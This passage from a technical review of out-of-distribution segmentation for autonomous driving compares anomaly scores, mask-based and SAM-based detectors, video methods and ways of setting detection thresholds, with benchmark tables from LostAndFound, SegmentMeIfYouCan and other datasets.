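with μ and σ taken from the class that the network predicts there. Suppose that road pixels have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, while train pixels have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A crate labelled "road" with a logit of 8 scores −2, and a real train with a logit of 6 scores 0. Before standardising, any threshold that marked the crate would also have marked the train.

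Jung and colleagues handle class borders separately. They find the borders in the network's predicted labels and replace the scores there with averages of nearby scores from inside the regions, working inwards in four steps. A final smoothing step removes isolated outliers. The table shows the effect of each step on the 100 Fishyscapes validation frames from LostAndFound.

| Score | AuPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
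|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 18.8 | 38.1 |
| Standardised by class | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Standardised, borders replaced | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| Standardised, borders replaced, smoothed | 36.6 | 14.5 |

Standardising accounts for nearly all of the fall in FPR95 and about half of the gain in AuPRC. The two filters help only after standardising. They lowered AuPRC by 1.5 points and raised FPR95 by 2.6 when applied to the unstandardised maximum logit, probably because they average neighbouring values that are on different scales. The whole procedure adds about 15 milliseconds to the 61 the network takes to process a full frame. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing might erase very small obstacles.

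They also measured how many ordinary labels the mask removes. They set each threshold to catch 95% of OOD pixels on the Fishyscapes frames and applied it to ordinary Cityscapes images. The network's mIoU fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with maximum softmax, 26.2% with maximum logit and 68.7% with the full standardised method.

### Energy on an unmodified network

The energy score uses all the logits z₁ to z_q:

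E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

The logarithm of the sum is at least the highest logit and exceeds it by at most log q, which is 2.94 for 19 classes. Energy is therefore close to the negative of the highest logit, and a higher energy suggests an unknown object. In the example above, the clear road has an energy of −12.0 and the crate −4.0. The kerb has a slightly lower energy than the road, −12.7, because two classes match it well, so it is scored as slightly more familiar.

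In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared these scores on two DeepLabv3+ networks with different backbones (the part of a network that extracts features). None of the results in the next table involved retraining.

| Score | Fishyscapes frames, ResNet-101: AuPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) | LostAndFound, WideResNet38: AuPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
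|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 6.0 | 45.6 | 38.2 | 18.6 |
| Entropy | 13.9 | 44.9 | 50.7 | 17.0 |
| Maximum logit | 18.8 | 38.1 | 65.5 | 15.6 |
| Energy | 25.8 | 32.3 | 66.4 | 15.7 |
| Standardised maximum logit, with filters | 36.6 | 14.5 | 25.9 | 44.5 |

On LostAndFound, energy improves AuPRC by almost 16 points over entropy but hardly changes FPR95. Energy ranks many unknown objects higher than entropy does, but it doesn't help much with the hardest 5% of pixels.

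Comparisons across papers are less reliable. In 2020, Chan and colleagues measured an AuPRC of 46% and an FPR95 of 35% for entropy on the same images, apparently with the same network.

The standardised score is best on the Fishyscapes frames and worst on LostAndFound. Tian and colleagues note that nearly all the known pixels evaluated in LostAndFound are road, so balancing the classes can't help much. That explains a lack of improvement better than it explains a loss of 40 points. Standardising may make detection worse here. If the network labels a crate "wall" with a logit typical of walls, the crate's standardised score looks normal, even though its original logit might have stood out from the road's.

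SegmentMeIfYouCan's results fit this explanation. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) lists an AuPRC of 46.8% for the standardised score on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 28.0% for maximum softmax. On RoadObstacle21, which counts only the road area, maximum softmax scores higher, at 15.7% compared with 3.4% for the standardised score.

### PEBAL: energy with the option to abstain

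Tian and colleagues' own method, PEBAL, retrains the network's final block on Cityscapes images with COCO objects pasted into them. It adds a twentieth output that lets the network abstain from choosing a known class. For a known pixel, the loss is

−log(f_y + f₂₀ / a), with a = E²

where f_y is the output for the correct class and f₂₀ is the output for abstaining. The penalty a depends on the pixel's energy. At an energy of −12, a is 144 and abstaining earns almost no credit. At −6, a falls to 36, so abstaining earns four times as much.

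A second loss separates the energies directly by penalising known pixels with an energy above −12 and pasted objects with an energy below −6. Two more terms favour smooth maps with few high values. After training, PEBAL uses the smoothed energy of the 19 known classes as its score.

PEBAL reached an AuPRC of 78.3% and an FPR95 of 0.8% on LostAndFound. To find the source of the gain, Tian and colleagues trained the same network with different losses on the same pasted objects.

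| Training loss | AuPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy, with an extra class | 69.0 | 8.0 |
| Energy | 70.2 | 8.9 |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 72.7 | 3.8 |
| Energy and abstention | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| Full PEBAL | 78.3 | 0.8 |

Energy's lead of almost 16 points over entropy shrinks to about one point when both use outlier data, and energy's FPR95 is then slightly worse. Most of PEBAL's remaining advantage comes from combining energy with abstention.

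PEBAL did much worse on unfamiliar roads. On RoadObstacle21, Shoeb and colleagues list an AuPRC of 5.0% for PEBAL, compared with 15.7% for maximum softmax and 85.1% for trained entropy. One possible reason is that gravel or wet asphalt may lower all the logits by the same amount, which would raise the energy of the whole road but leave its entropy unchanged. Entropy's insensitivity to such shifts makes it miss the crate, but could help it avoid false detections here.

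In *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes*, Zeng and Tomite (2024) describe a similar problem for logit-based scores in general. Changes in lighting or road material can move the features of a pixel from a known class away from those the network associates with that class, which lowers all the pixel's logits. Their remedy needs no retraining and is applied before the logits are computed. It repeatedly mixes each pixel's features with those of similar pixels in the same part of the image, so that an oddly lit patch of road becomes more like the rest of the road. They report that this consistently improves existing detectors.

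### Networks that predict whole masks

Mask2Former, a more recent segmentation network, predicts regions instead of classifying each pixel separately. It has a fixed number of learned queries, often 100. Each query produces a soft mask, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a set of class probabilities for the mask as a whole. The score for class k at a pixel is

L_k = Σ Pₙ(k) Mₙ

where the sum runs over the queries, Pₙ(k) is the probability of class k for query n, and Mₙ is that query's mask value at the pixel. These scores need not sum to 1. A pixel outside every mask scores close to 0 for all classes, which softmax over a single pixel's classes cannot express.

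Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, built a score on this property. They found that most queries specialise in one class and can segment it almost as well when the other queries are removed from the calculation, except for rare classes such as train and bus. RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the class scores after squashing each with the tanh function, and reverses the sign:

RbA = −Σ tanh(L_k)

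| Invented pixel | Class scores | Highest score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the road | 0.98 for one class | 0.98 | −0.75 |
| Kerb | 0.50 for each of two classes | 0.50 | −0.92 |
| Unclear background | 0.20 for each of four classes | 0.20 | −0.79 |
| Unknown object | 0.01 for each of 19 classes | 0.01 | −0.19 |

Higher RbA values suggest an unknown object. Using only the highest class score makes the kerb and the background look suspicious, but RbA groups both with the road because it adds up their weaker class scores.

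Without outlier data, RbA reaches an AuPRC of 87.9% on RoadObstacle21, slightly higher than trained entropy, and an FPR95 of 3.3%. Fine-tuning on pasted COCO objects improves these to 95.1% and 0.08%. But the networks also differ. RbA uses a backbone with about 200 million parameters, and the benchmark does not include entropy on that network. Nayal and colleagues say that fine-tuning does not harm segmentation of the known classes, while Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points of mIoU in their own experiments.

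Mask2Anomaly, by Rai and colleagues, shows how much a network can improve without a new score. It subtracts the highest class score from 1, which is maximum softmax adapted to masks. All the rows below use that score on the Fishyscapes validation frames from LostAndFound.

| Network and training | AuPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 backbone | 10.6 | 89.4 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-S backbone | 31.0 | 36.8 |
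| ResNet-50, with attention to the background | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| The same, with outlier training | 69.0 | 24.1 |
| The same, with background classes cleared | 69.4 | 9.5 |

Predicting masks is not enough on its own, since the first row has a worse FPR95 than maximum softmax on an ordinary DeepLabv3+. A stronger backbone triples AuPRC. Queries normally attend only inside their current mask, but in the third row Mask2Anomaly makes them attend outside it as well. Outlier training then brings the largest gain in AuPRC. The last step sets the score to zero on classes such as vegetation, sky and building, which would also erase an unknown object that the network had confidently given one of those labels.

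In *Maskomaly*, Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023) found that some queries in an unmodified Mask2Former already produce masks around unknown objects. Standard processing discards these masks. Maskomaly gives a pixel a high score if it lies outside all known-class masks, and raises the score further if it lies inside one of the masks that tend to cover unknown objects. Where two known-class masks overlap, it sets the first part of the score close to zero to suppress false alarms at the border.

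On RoadAnomaly21, Maskomaly reaches an AuPRC of 93.4% and an FPR95 of 6.9%, compared with 86.1% and 15.9% for RbA without outlier data. Maskomaly is not trained on unknown objects, but it still depends on a few examples of them, because Ackermann and Sakaridis used the benchmark's ten labelled validation images to identify the useful queries.

### The threshold on a new scale

All these scores still need a threshold, and for maximum logit and energy, that threshold is meaningful only for the network it was chosen for. Ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the logits, so two equally accurate networks may need very different thresholds. For example, adding 5 to every logit would leave the labels and probabilities unchanged, but a maximum-logit threshold of 8 would have to become 13. Standardising removes this shift, but it needs new statistics for each network.

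Normalised entropy avoids this problem because its scale is fixed, but the error rate at a given threshold can still change. Entropy training, for example, raised the number of false alarms at t = 0.5 by about half.

Ackermann and Sakaridis propose the maximal detection margin to measure how much error in the threshold a method can tolerate. It is the width of the longest interval of thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, over which F1 stays above a chosen level. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images, Maskomaly keeps F1 above 60% over 67% of the scale, and trained entropy over only 25%. Trained entropy ranks pixels better, with an AuPRC of 79.7% against 70.9%, but its threshold is easier to get wrong.

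The margin depends on how a method spaces its scores. If entropy worked for thresholds between 0.30 and 0.55, stretching that part of the scale to run from 0.1 to 0.9 would more than triple the margin without changing the masks. A wide margin makes it easier to choose a threshold by hand, but it does not show that the threshold will suit another city.

### The case for keeping entropy

Entropy, maximum logit and energy come from a single pass through an ordinary segmentation network, while RbA, Mask2Anomaly and Maskomaly require a network that predicts masks. Shoeb and colleagues note that such scores usually don't transfer to other network designs and that the largest backbones are impractical for real-time use in a car.

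The stronger argument is that entropy improves a lot with training. Shoeb and colleagues compared three options on one network with DINOv2, a modern pretrained encoder, using the version of LostAndFound without people and bicycles.

| Method | AuPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Averaged component F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 36.9 | 14.9 | 30.4 |
| Maximum logit | 60.2 | 12.9 | 41.3 |
| Entropy after outlier training | 85.4 | 1.2 | 58.8 |

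Changing the score raises AuPRC by 23 points, while training the entropy raises it by 49 but lowers mIoU by about two points. The trained network has better AuPRC and FPR95 than all 16 methods in the survey's ranking for this dataset. On RoadObstacle21, its AuPRC of 81.5% is well below RbA's 95.1%. The survey lists the same AuPRC of 42.73% for untrained entropy and maximum logit on that track, which may be a copying error, so LostAndFound gives the clearer comparison.

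Few of the leading methods in the 2025 survey use entropy. Of the six with the highest AuPRC on RoadObstacle21, four build on Mask2Former, which makes predictions for whole regions: RbA, Mask2Anomaly, EAM (which combines outlier scores for masks and pixels) and UNO (which adds a query trained to find unknown objects). SAFe, from 2026, also uses predictions for whole regions. The other two of the six, UEM and LR, use a likelihood ratio, which compares how well a pixel fits the outlier training data with how well it fits the known classes. UEM computes this ratio in a separate module, so the original network keeps its accuracy on known classes. LR groups pixels into regions with a separate segmentation model and has the highest averaged component F1 on RoadObstacle21, 78.4% against 57.4% for RbA.

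## 2023 to 2026: deciding on regions instead of single pixels

Even with better scores, most detectors still make their final decision by comparing each pixel separately with one threshold for the whole image. Since 2023, several research groups have argued that this step causes many of the remaining errors, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and should get the same decision. The meta classifier of 2020 already judged whole segments, but it could only accept or reject those that the threshold had produced. The newer methods also redraw the segments using large pretrained models.

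In *OoDDINO*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a single street image. Thresholding its score map at 50% captures the whole unknown object but also marks a lot of background. Raising the threshold to 75% removes much of that background, but also parts of the object. They point out that typical scores vary across an image, so a threshold that suits the object may not suit the background around it.

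If the outline of an object is known, a detector can average the scores inside it and apply the threshold to the average. Suppose a crate covers 100 pixels, of which 60 score 0.9 and 40 score 0.3. A pixel threshold of 0.5 marks only the 60, but the average is 0.66, so the same threshold marks the whole crate. Averaging can also lose an object. If 30 pixels score 0.9 and the other 70 score 0.2, the average is 0.41 and the method misses the crate, although a pixel threshold would have marked 30 pixels.

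### UGainS: from uncertain points to whole objects

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever lies at a given point or inside a given box, without naming it. *UGainS* (Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM to get object outlines from uncertain pixels. It computes RbA scores and keeps the pixels above a threshold. From these it picks 50 points, each as far as possible from those already chosen, so that most of them don't fall on one large object.

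SAM produces three masks for each point, and UGainS keeps the best one. It gives each mask the average RbA score of its pixels, removes near-duplicate masks, and then adds the mask scores to the original pixel scores.

The same procedure works with other scores. The table shows its effect on the 100 Fishyscapes validation frames from LostAndFound.

| Score | AuPRC (%) before | AuPRC (%) with UGainS | FPR95 (%) before | FPR95 (%) with UGainS |
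|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 4.6 | 10.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 28.8 | 30.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Trained entropy | 41.3 | 48.0 | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| DenseHybrid | 69.8 | 71.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| RbA | 75.6 | 80.1 | 7.5 | 6.6 |

AuPRC rises for every score, but FPR95 improves only for RbA. SAM probably sharpens the outlines of objects that already stood out, while the least conspicuous objects never receive a point.

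Further tests support this explanation. The 50 points land on only 72% of the objects. When Nekrasov and colleagues used the mask scores alone, FPR95 was 99.5%, because too many OOD pixels lay outside every mask. Adding the original pixel scores lowered it to 6.6%, so the method still depends on them.

Increasing the number of prompt points from 50 to 300 lowered AuPRC from 80.1% to 78.6% because the additional points produced more false masks. Prompting SAM on a regular grid of 1,024 points, regardless of uncertainty, gave a lower FPR95 (5.2%) than the full method but also a lower AuPRC (73.9%).

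Nekrasov and colleagues also measured instance AP, an average precision that requires a separate mask for each object and counts small and large objects equally. UGainS reached about 29%. Even when they gave SAM one correct point per object, instance AP was only 50%, so better points alone would not be enough. They calculate that a detector finding only the 25 largest of the 188 objects in these frames would score 69% AuPRC but 14% instance AP.

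### S2M: prompts instead of a pixel threshold

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*, argue that a suitable threshold is hard to choose and that thresholding can produce fragmented, inaccurate masks. Their method, S2M ("score to mask"), generates prompts from the score map, aimed at unknown objects, and a promptable segmentation model then draws the masks. These masks are the final output, so the method needs no pixel threshold.

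Zhao and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% in IoU and 40% in mean F1 over the previous best methods, across Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly. These measures suit S2M because they evaluate the mask it outputs. In the paper's opening figure, Zhao and colleagues compare S2M with masks produced at optimal thresholds by PEBAL and RPL, another pixel-scoring detector, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the rougher masks in those examples.

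S2M still has to select which parts of the score map to turn into prompts. If this step misses a crate, the segmentation model gets no prompt to outline it. Moving the decision to this step may also make it harder to adjust, since an engineer can no longer reduce false alarms just by raising a threshold.

### OoDDINO: different thresholds inside and outside boxes

OoDDINO still thresholds individual pixels, but it uses two thresholds. Grounding DINO, a detector that can find objects from text descriptions, first draws boxes around possible unknown objects. Liu and colleagues improve the boxes by giving the detector three additional maps, one of which shows softmax entropy. A small network then predicts one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for pixels outside. The two thresholds are meant to capture complete objects inside the boxes and suppress noise elsewhere.

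Before predicting the thresholds, OoDDINO rescales each pixel score I:

I′ = 0.3 + 0.5 / (1 + e^−(I − μ))

For a pixel inside the boxes, μ is the average score inside them, and for any other pixel it is the average score outside. A pixel with the average score for its region is rescaled to 0.55 in either region. The rescaling therefore removes most of the average difference between the two regions, and the learned thresholds have to restore any useful part of it.

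Liu and colleagues added OoDDINO to two existing detectors, RPL and RbA, and tested them on SegmentMeIfYouCan. All values are percentages.

| Test set and detector | AuPRC | FPR95 | Average sIoU | Averaged component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21, RPL | 83.4 | 11.7 | 49.7 | 30.1 |
| RoadAnomaly21, RPL with OoDDINO | 87.3 | 7.8 | 48.1 | 56.1 |
| RoadAnomaly21, RbA | 90.9 | 11.6 | 55.7 | 46.8 |
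| RoadAnomaly21, RbA with OoDDINO | 85.6 | 7.7 | 46.2 | 54.9 |
| RoadObstacle21, RPL | 85.9 | 0.6 | 52.6 | 56.6 |
| RoadObstacle21, RPL with OoDDINO | 94.1 | 0.06 | 67.7 | 86.5 |
| RoadObstacle21, RbA | 91.8 | 0.5 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| RoadObstacle21, RbA with OoDDINO | 94.5 | 0.05 | 73.0 | 89.9 |

On RoadObstacle21, the method improves object coverage and greatly reduces errors, as intended. On RoadAnomaly21, average sIoU falls for both detectors, so the masks cover the real objects less well. Component F1 still rises there, which must be largely due to fewer false segments.

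The gain from adding OoDDINO to RbA also depends on which version of RbA is the baseline. Delić and colleagues report an AuPRC of 94.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 95.1% on RoadObstacle21 for RbA. These scores match or exceed those that Liu and colleagues report for RbA with OoDDINO on both test sets.

To see which parts matter, Liu and colleagues tested several versions with RPL on the older RoadAnomaly set.

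| Version | AuPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RPL alone | 71.6 | 17.7 |
| Standard boxes, everything outside cleared | 63.3 | 28.5 |
| Standard boxes, learned thresholds | 76.6 | 12.6 |
| Improved boxes, no learned thresholds | 85.1 | 9.6 |
| Full method without rescaling | 72.4 | 18.4 |
| Full method | 87.1 | 4.8 |

The second row shows what happens when a box misses an object and the method treats everything outside the boxes as known. Learned thresholds make such misses less serious, because a pixel outside the boxes can still enter the mask if its score is high enough. Small objects remain a weakness even with the improved detector, whose boxes have an average precision on the obstacle images of 0.47 for small objects and 0.87 for large ones.

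Better boxes improve AuPRC more than learned thresholds do. Without rescaling, the full method is hardly better than RPL alone, so learning the thresholds is not enough.

### How a ranking can credit a learned threshold

AuPRC and FPR95 depend on how pixels rank against each other, and learning a single threshold for an image should not change that ranking within the image. OoDDINO can change it because it uses two thresholds, one inside boxes and one outside. Suppose a crate pixel inside a box scores 0.5 and a road pixel outside scores 0.6, so the road pixel ranks first. If the threshold is 0.4 inside the box and 0.7 outside, the crate pixel is 0.1 above its threshold and the road pixel is 0.1 below. Ranking the pixels by score minus threshold puts the crate pixel first, which improves AuPRC.

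Raising both thresholds by 0.2 would remove both pixels from the mask but leave this order unchanged. The ranking measures therefore depend on the difference between the two thresholds and don't measure whether their overall level is right. Component F1 would test the level only if Liu and colleagues submitted their own masks, because the benchmark chooses its own threshold by default.

The description of OoDDINO leaves some doubt about what the benchmark scored. The method is supposed to turn the distance from the threshold into a value between 0 and 1 and mark pixels above 0.5, but the printed formula gives values between 1 and 2 for some pixels inside the boxes, so it probably contains an error. The training loss also includes a term meant to keep the two thresholds apart, but minimising it would pull them together unless its weight is negative.

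### SAFe: averaging over the whole image

SAFe (Delić and colleagues, September 2026) first scores how unusual each location's features are for the known classes. It does not need an uncertain pixel or a box to start a region. The features come from DINOv3, a family of encoders pretrained without labels. For each of three feature maps, a model called a normalizing flow estimates how probable the features are under each class, and SAFe combines the results into one score.

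SAM 3, a later version of SAM, then divides the image into masks from a regular grid of points. SAFe averages the scores inside each mask, and where masks overlap, it takes a weighted average of their scores. Finally, it prompts SAM 3 with the names of road, sky and the other background classes, and gives every pixel in the resulting masks the lowest score in the image.

Delić and colleagues also applied the last two steps to other detectors. The table shows the results on the Fishyscapes validation frames from LostAndFound.

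| Detector and measure (%) | Original scores | Averaged over masks | Averaged, background cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, AuPRC | 40.6 | 66.5 | 73.1 |
| PixOOD, FPR95 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| UNO, AuPRC | 81.8 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| UNO, FPR95 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| SAFe, AuPRC | 60.4 | 77.2 | 81.3 |
| SAFe, FPR95 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 11.0 |

Averaging raises AuPRC by 7 to 26 points but makes FPR95 worse for all three detectors. Delić and colleagues explain that a few noisy locations can raise the score of an entire known region. For instance, a strange reflection in a shop window might cause the method to mark the whole window.

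Clearing the background corrects this for PixOOD and UNO, but SAFe's FPR95 rises further. One possible reason is that the mask for "road" sometimes includes a small obstacle. If clearing erases 4% of the OOD pixels, the detector has to detect 95 of every 96 that remain to reach 95% recall, which requires a much lower threshold. On RoadAnomaly, where objects are larger, the two steps together improve SAFe's AuPRC from 89.7% to 93.7% and its FPR95 from 7.6% to 5.8%.

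SAFe also separates individual objects better than UGainS, with an instance AP of 41.7% compared with 27.2% on the obstacle images of the OoDIS benchmark. But SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process a frame of 2048 by 1024 pixels on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres. SAM 3 accounts for three-quarters of the processing time.

### Searching for gaps in the road

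Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use SAM 2 to outline the road and treat gaps in the outlined area as possible obstacles. They segment the road because its appearance is fairly predictable, while an unknown object has no fixed appearance to search for. They prompt the model with three points low in the image, where they expect road, and two points higher up, where they do not. A box restricts the search to the lower 70% of the frame.

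SAM 2 gives each pixel a logit ℓ, which is high if the pixel probably belongs to the road. The OOD score reverses this confidence:

s = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^−ℓ)

A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.02, and a logit of −4 gives 0.98. The method fills holes in the road outline, widens it by 10 pixels, and marks the pixels inside it that score above 0.5. It then discards segments smaller than 200 pixels, and segments of 500 pixels or more that touch the bottom of the image, which usually show the car's own bonnet.

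A second pretrained model, Depth Anything V2, estimates relative depth from the same image on a scale from 0 to 1. For each remaining segment, the method compares the median depth inside it with the median depth of a surrounding ring of road. It discards the segment if the two medians differ by less than 0.001, which should remove a manhole cover but keep a crate.

The next table shows the averaged component F1 after each step. SOS is a set of 20 real video sequences from *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022).

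| Steps applied | SOS (%) | LostAndFound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and widened road outline | 2.9 | 48.9 |
| Bonnet removed | 2.9 | 49.1 |
| Small segments removed | 23.0 | 48.9 |
| Depth check | 33.7 | 49.6 |

The filters are crucial on SOS but barely matter on LostAndFound. The size filter slightly lowers the score on LostAndFound, probably because it removes some real objects. Its limit is 200 pixels, four times what SegmentMeIfYouCan uses for road obstacles.

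The prompts affect the results even more. With a single point on the road, AuPRC on SOS is 7.1%. Four more points raise it to 18.9%, and the box raises it to 93.3%. The prompt positions assume a typical forward-facing camera, and an obstacle close to the car can cover one of the points that should mark road.

On RoadObstacle21, the method reaches an AuPRC of 51.3% and a component F1 of 43.2% without any training on street scenes or unknown objects. Varghese and colleagues compare it with other uncertainty methods, the best of which has an AuPRC of 30.7%. They leave out trained entropy, which scored 85.1% in 2021. On RoadAnomaly21, its AuPRC is 14.6%, about the same as a random ranking, because the method searches only the road and many of that dataset's objects are off the road.

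Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that the depth check works mainly for three-dimensional obstacles, and argue that flat ones are usually less dangerous. But a metal plate lying level with the road fails the check just as a manhole cover does. A small, distant object might also fail, because the ring includes road both in front of it and behind it, so the ring's median depth may be close to the object's.

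### The cut-offs that remain

None of these methods avoids cut-offs altogether. Some apply them to the uncertainty score, and others to the size, shape or overlap of regions.

| Method | Cut-offs on the score | Other settings that affect the mask |
|---|---|---|
| UGainS | One to select candidate pixels, another to turn the final map into a mask | 50 points per image; the overlap at which masks count as duplicates |
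| S2M | None on the final mask | The rule for placing prompts |
| OoDDINO | Two learned thresholds and a fixed cut at 0.5 | A transition width of 0.1; a rescaled range from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| SAFe | One on the final map, chosen on validation images to separate objects | SAM 3 masks cut at 0.5; an overlap of at least 0.5 between a mask and a marked region |
| SAM 2 with depth | A fixed cut at 0.5 | Segment sizes of 200 and 500 pixels; a depth difference of 0.001 |

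Some of these settings strongly affect the results. When Liu and colleagues moved OoDDINO's rescaled range from 0.3–0.8 to 0.1–0.6, AuPRC on RoadAnomaly fell from 87.1% to 81.7%. They appear to have chosen the range on the same images they used for the final result, so the reported score may be slightly too high.

Varghese and colleagues say that their threshold of 0.5 needs no careful tuning. Their scores have two peaks, near 0 and near 1, so moving the threshold should change the classification of few pixels. They report no results at other thresholds. The argument is plausible for pixel counts, since only pixels with logits between −2.2 and 2.2 have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

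Even a small share of such pixels could matter if they form segments. If the road covers 500,000 pixels and 0.5% of them have intermediate scores, those 2,500 pixels would be enough for 12 segments that pass the size filter. Counting false segments and missed objects at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 would show whether the pixels form segments or lie scattered along borders.

The scores can also be wrong even when they form two peaks. At almost any threshold, the mask will include a manhole cover that scores 0.98 and miss a crate that SAM 2 confidently includes in the road. On SOS, the method has an AuPRC of 93.3%, higher than RbA's 89.5%, but its component F1 is 33.7% against RbA's 53.6%. If the threshold has little effect, adjusting it can do little to correct these errors, and the other filters have to remove them.

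### Benchmark scores in late 2026

Different methods lead the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks in the comparison Delić and colleagues published in September 2026. The table includes the 2021 result for trained entropy as a reference.

| Method | RoadObstacle21 AuPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) | RoadAnomaly21 AuPRC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained entropy | 85.1 | 0.8 | 85.5 | 15.0 |
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.1 | 94.5 | 4.6 |
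| UEM | 94.4 | 0.1 | 95.6 | 4.7 |
| UNO | 93.2 | 0.2 | 96.3 | 2.0 |
| SAFe | 95.5 | 0.04 | 95.9 | 4.1 |

SAFe leads on road obstacles by 0.4 points of AuPRC, and UNO leads on RoadAnomaly21 by the same margin. A false positive rate of 0.04% at 95% recall on RoadObstacle21 means that about 88% of marked pixels belong to real obstacles, compared with 27% for trained entropy.

This comparison does not include object-level scores. On RoadObstacle21, OoDDINO with RbA has a reported averaged component F1 of 89.9%, well above LR's 78.4%. On RoadAnomaly21, its best component F1 is only 56.1%.

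Detectors that score almost the same on SegmentMeIfYouCan can also differ widely on other datasets. Delić and colleagues took detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested them on ISSU's separate road-obstacle images from India. UNO and RbA both have an FPR95 of 0.2% or less on RoadObstacle21, but on the Indian images UNO's was 90.8% and RbA's was 68.9%. SAFe's was 1.7% there and PixOOD's was 5.1%. SAFe and PixOOD use features from large pretrained encoders that they leave unchanged, which may explain why they did better on unfamiliar roads.

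### What video adds

A real obstacle usually stays in view for several frames, while a false alarm caused by a reflection may disappear at once. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors can use this difference. They compared nine single-frame methods and two existing video networks with two video methods of their own. The better of their two methods, CC-SAM2, adds a trained decoder for the known classes to SAM 2 and processes two consecutive frames. It gives a high OOD score to pixels that fit none of these classes well.

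The evaluation used four datasets, including a new one called AsRO, which has 12,480 frames from long recordings in China. Only two of the single-frame methods were tested on AsRO.

| Dataset | FPR95 (%), CC-SAM2 | FPR95 (%), best single-frame method | Component F1 (%), CC-SAM2 | Component F1 (%), best single-frame method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 6.2 | 22.8 | 14.7 | 46.7 |
| SOS | 3.7 | 7.7 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
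| Lidar-SOD, India | 25.6 | 26.1 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| AsRO, China | 3.9 | 64.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on every dataset, but single-frame methods outline objects better on the first three. On AsRO, every method's component F1 is below 1%, and even CC-SAM2 has an AuPRC of only 2.1%.

The study also measures consistency over time, by checking which obstacle and background pixels a detector labels correctly in every frame of a clip. CC-SAM2 is the most consistent on three datasets. On SOS, however, maximum logit scores 60.2% and CC-SAM2 scores 43.3%, even though maximum logit treats each frame separately.

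It is unclear how much of CC-SAM2's advantage comes from video, because it also uses a stronger pretrained model than most of its competitors and the study does not report single-frame results. On LostAndFound, none of the other video networks has a lower FPR95 than the best single-frame method. Giving CC-SAM2 more frames did not help overall. On SOS, going from two frames to eight cut AuPRC from 65.3% to 16.9% and raised FPR95 from 3.5% to 6.1%. Rai and colleagues suggest that the frames, at about three per second, were too far apart for the additional ones to be useful.

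A simpler way to use video is to detect objects in each frame and then link the detections. Varghese and colleagues match segments that overlap between frames and confirm a new object only after it has appeared in consecutive frames. This should suppress brief false alarms, but it adds a short delay. Their tracking accuracy on SOS was still slightly below zero, so misses, false alarms and identity errors together outnumbered the labelled object appearances. UNO combined with SAM 2 reached 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also uses later frames, which are not yet available in a moving car.

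## 2022 to 2026: setting the threshold before deployment

Benchmarks set each detector's threshold using the test labels, and OoDDINO trains a network to predict its thresholds. A manufacturer has no labels for the roads its cars will drive on, but it still has to set the threshold t before the cars go on sale. The three main ways to do this each need different data.

| Rule | What the engineers decide | Data needed |
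|---|---|---|
| False-alarm budget | How many false alarms to tolerate | Ordinary driving without unknown objects |
| Cost ratio | How many false alarms one missed object is worth | Labelled unknown objects, and an estimate of how often cars meet them |
| Bound on misses | What average share of misses to tolerate | Labelled unknown objects from many independent scenes |

### A budget for false alarms

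The simplest rule for setting the threshold uses recordings of ordinary driving. Engineers run the detector on them, count the predicted segments at each threshold and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the count within the allowed number of false segments. If the recordings contain no unknown objects, every predicted segment is false, so someone only has to check for objects such as crates or sheep and doesn't have to outline anything.

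On 1,203 LostAndFound images, the entropy-trained network produced 327 false segments at t = 0.6 and 1,215 at t = 0.5. A budget of one false segment per image therefore selects 0.6 from the tested thresholds, and the network misses 613 objects at that setting. Before retraining, the same budget would have selected 0.5, with 662 misses. The budget limits false alarms but not misses, which depend on the detector.

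A deployed system would need a much stricter limit on false alarms. At ten frames a second, the retrained network would produce about 4,000 false segments an hour even at t = 0.7. If each false patch stayed in view for 20 frames, there would still be about 200 separate alarms an hour.

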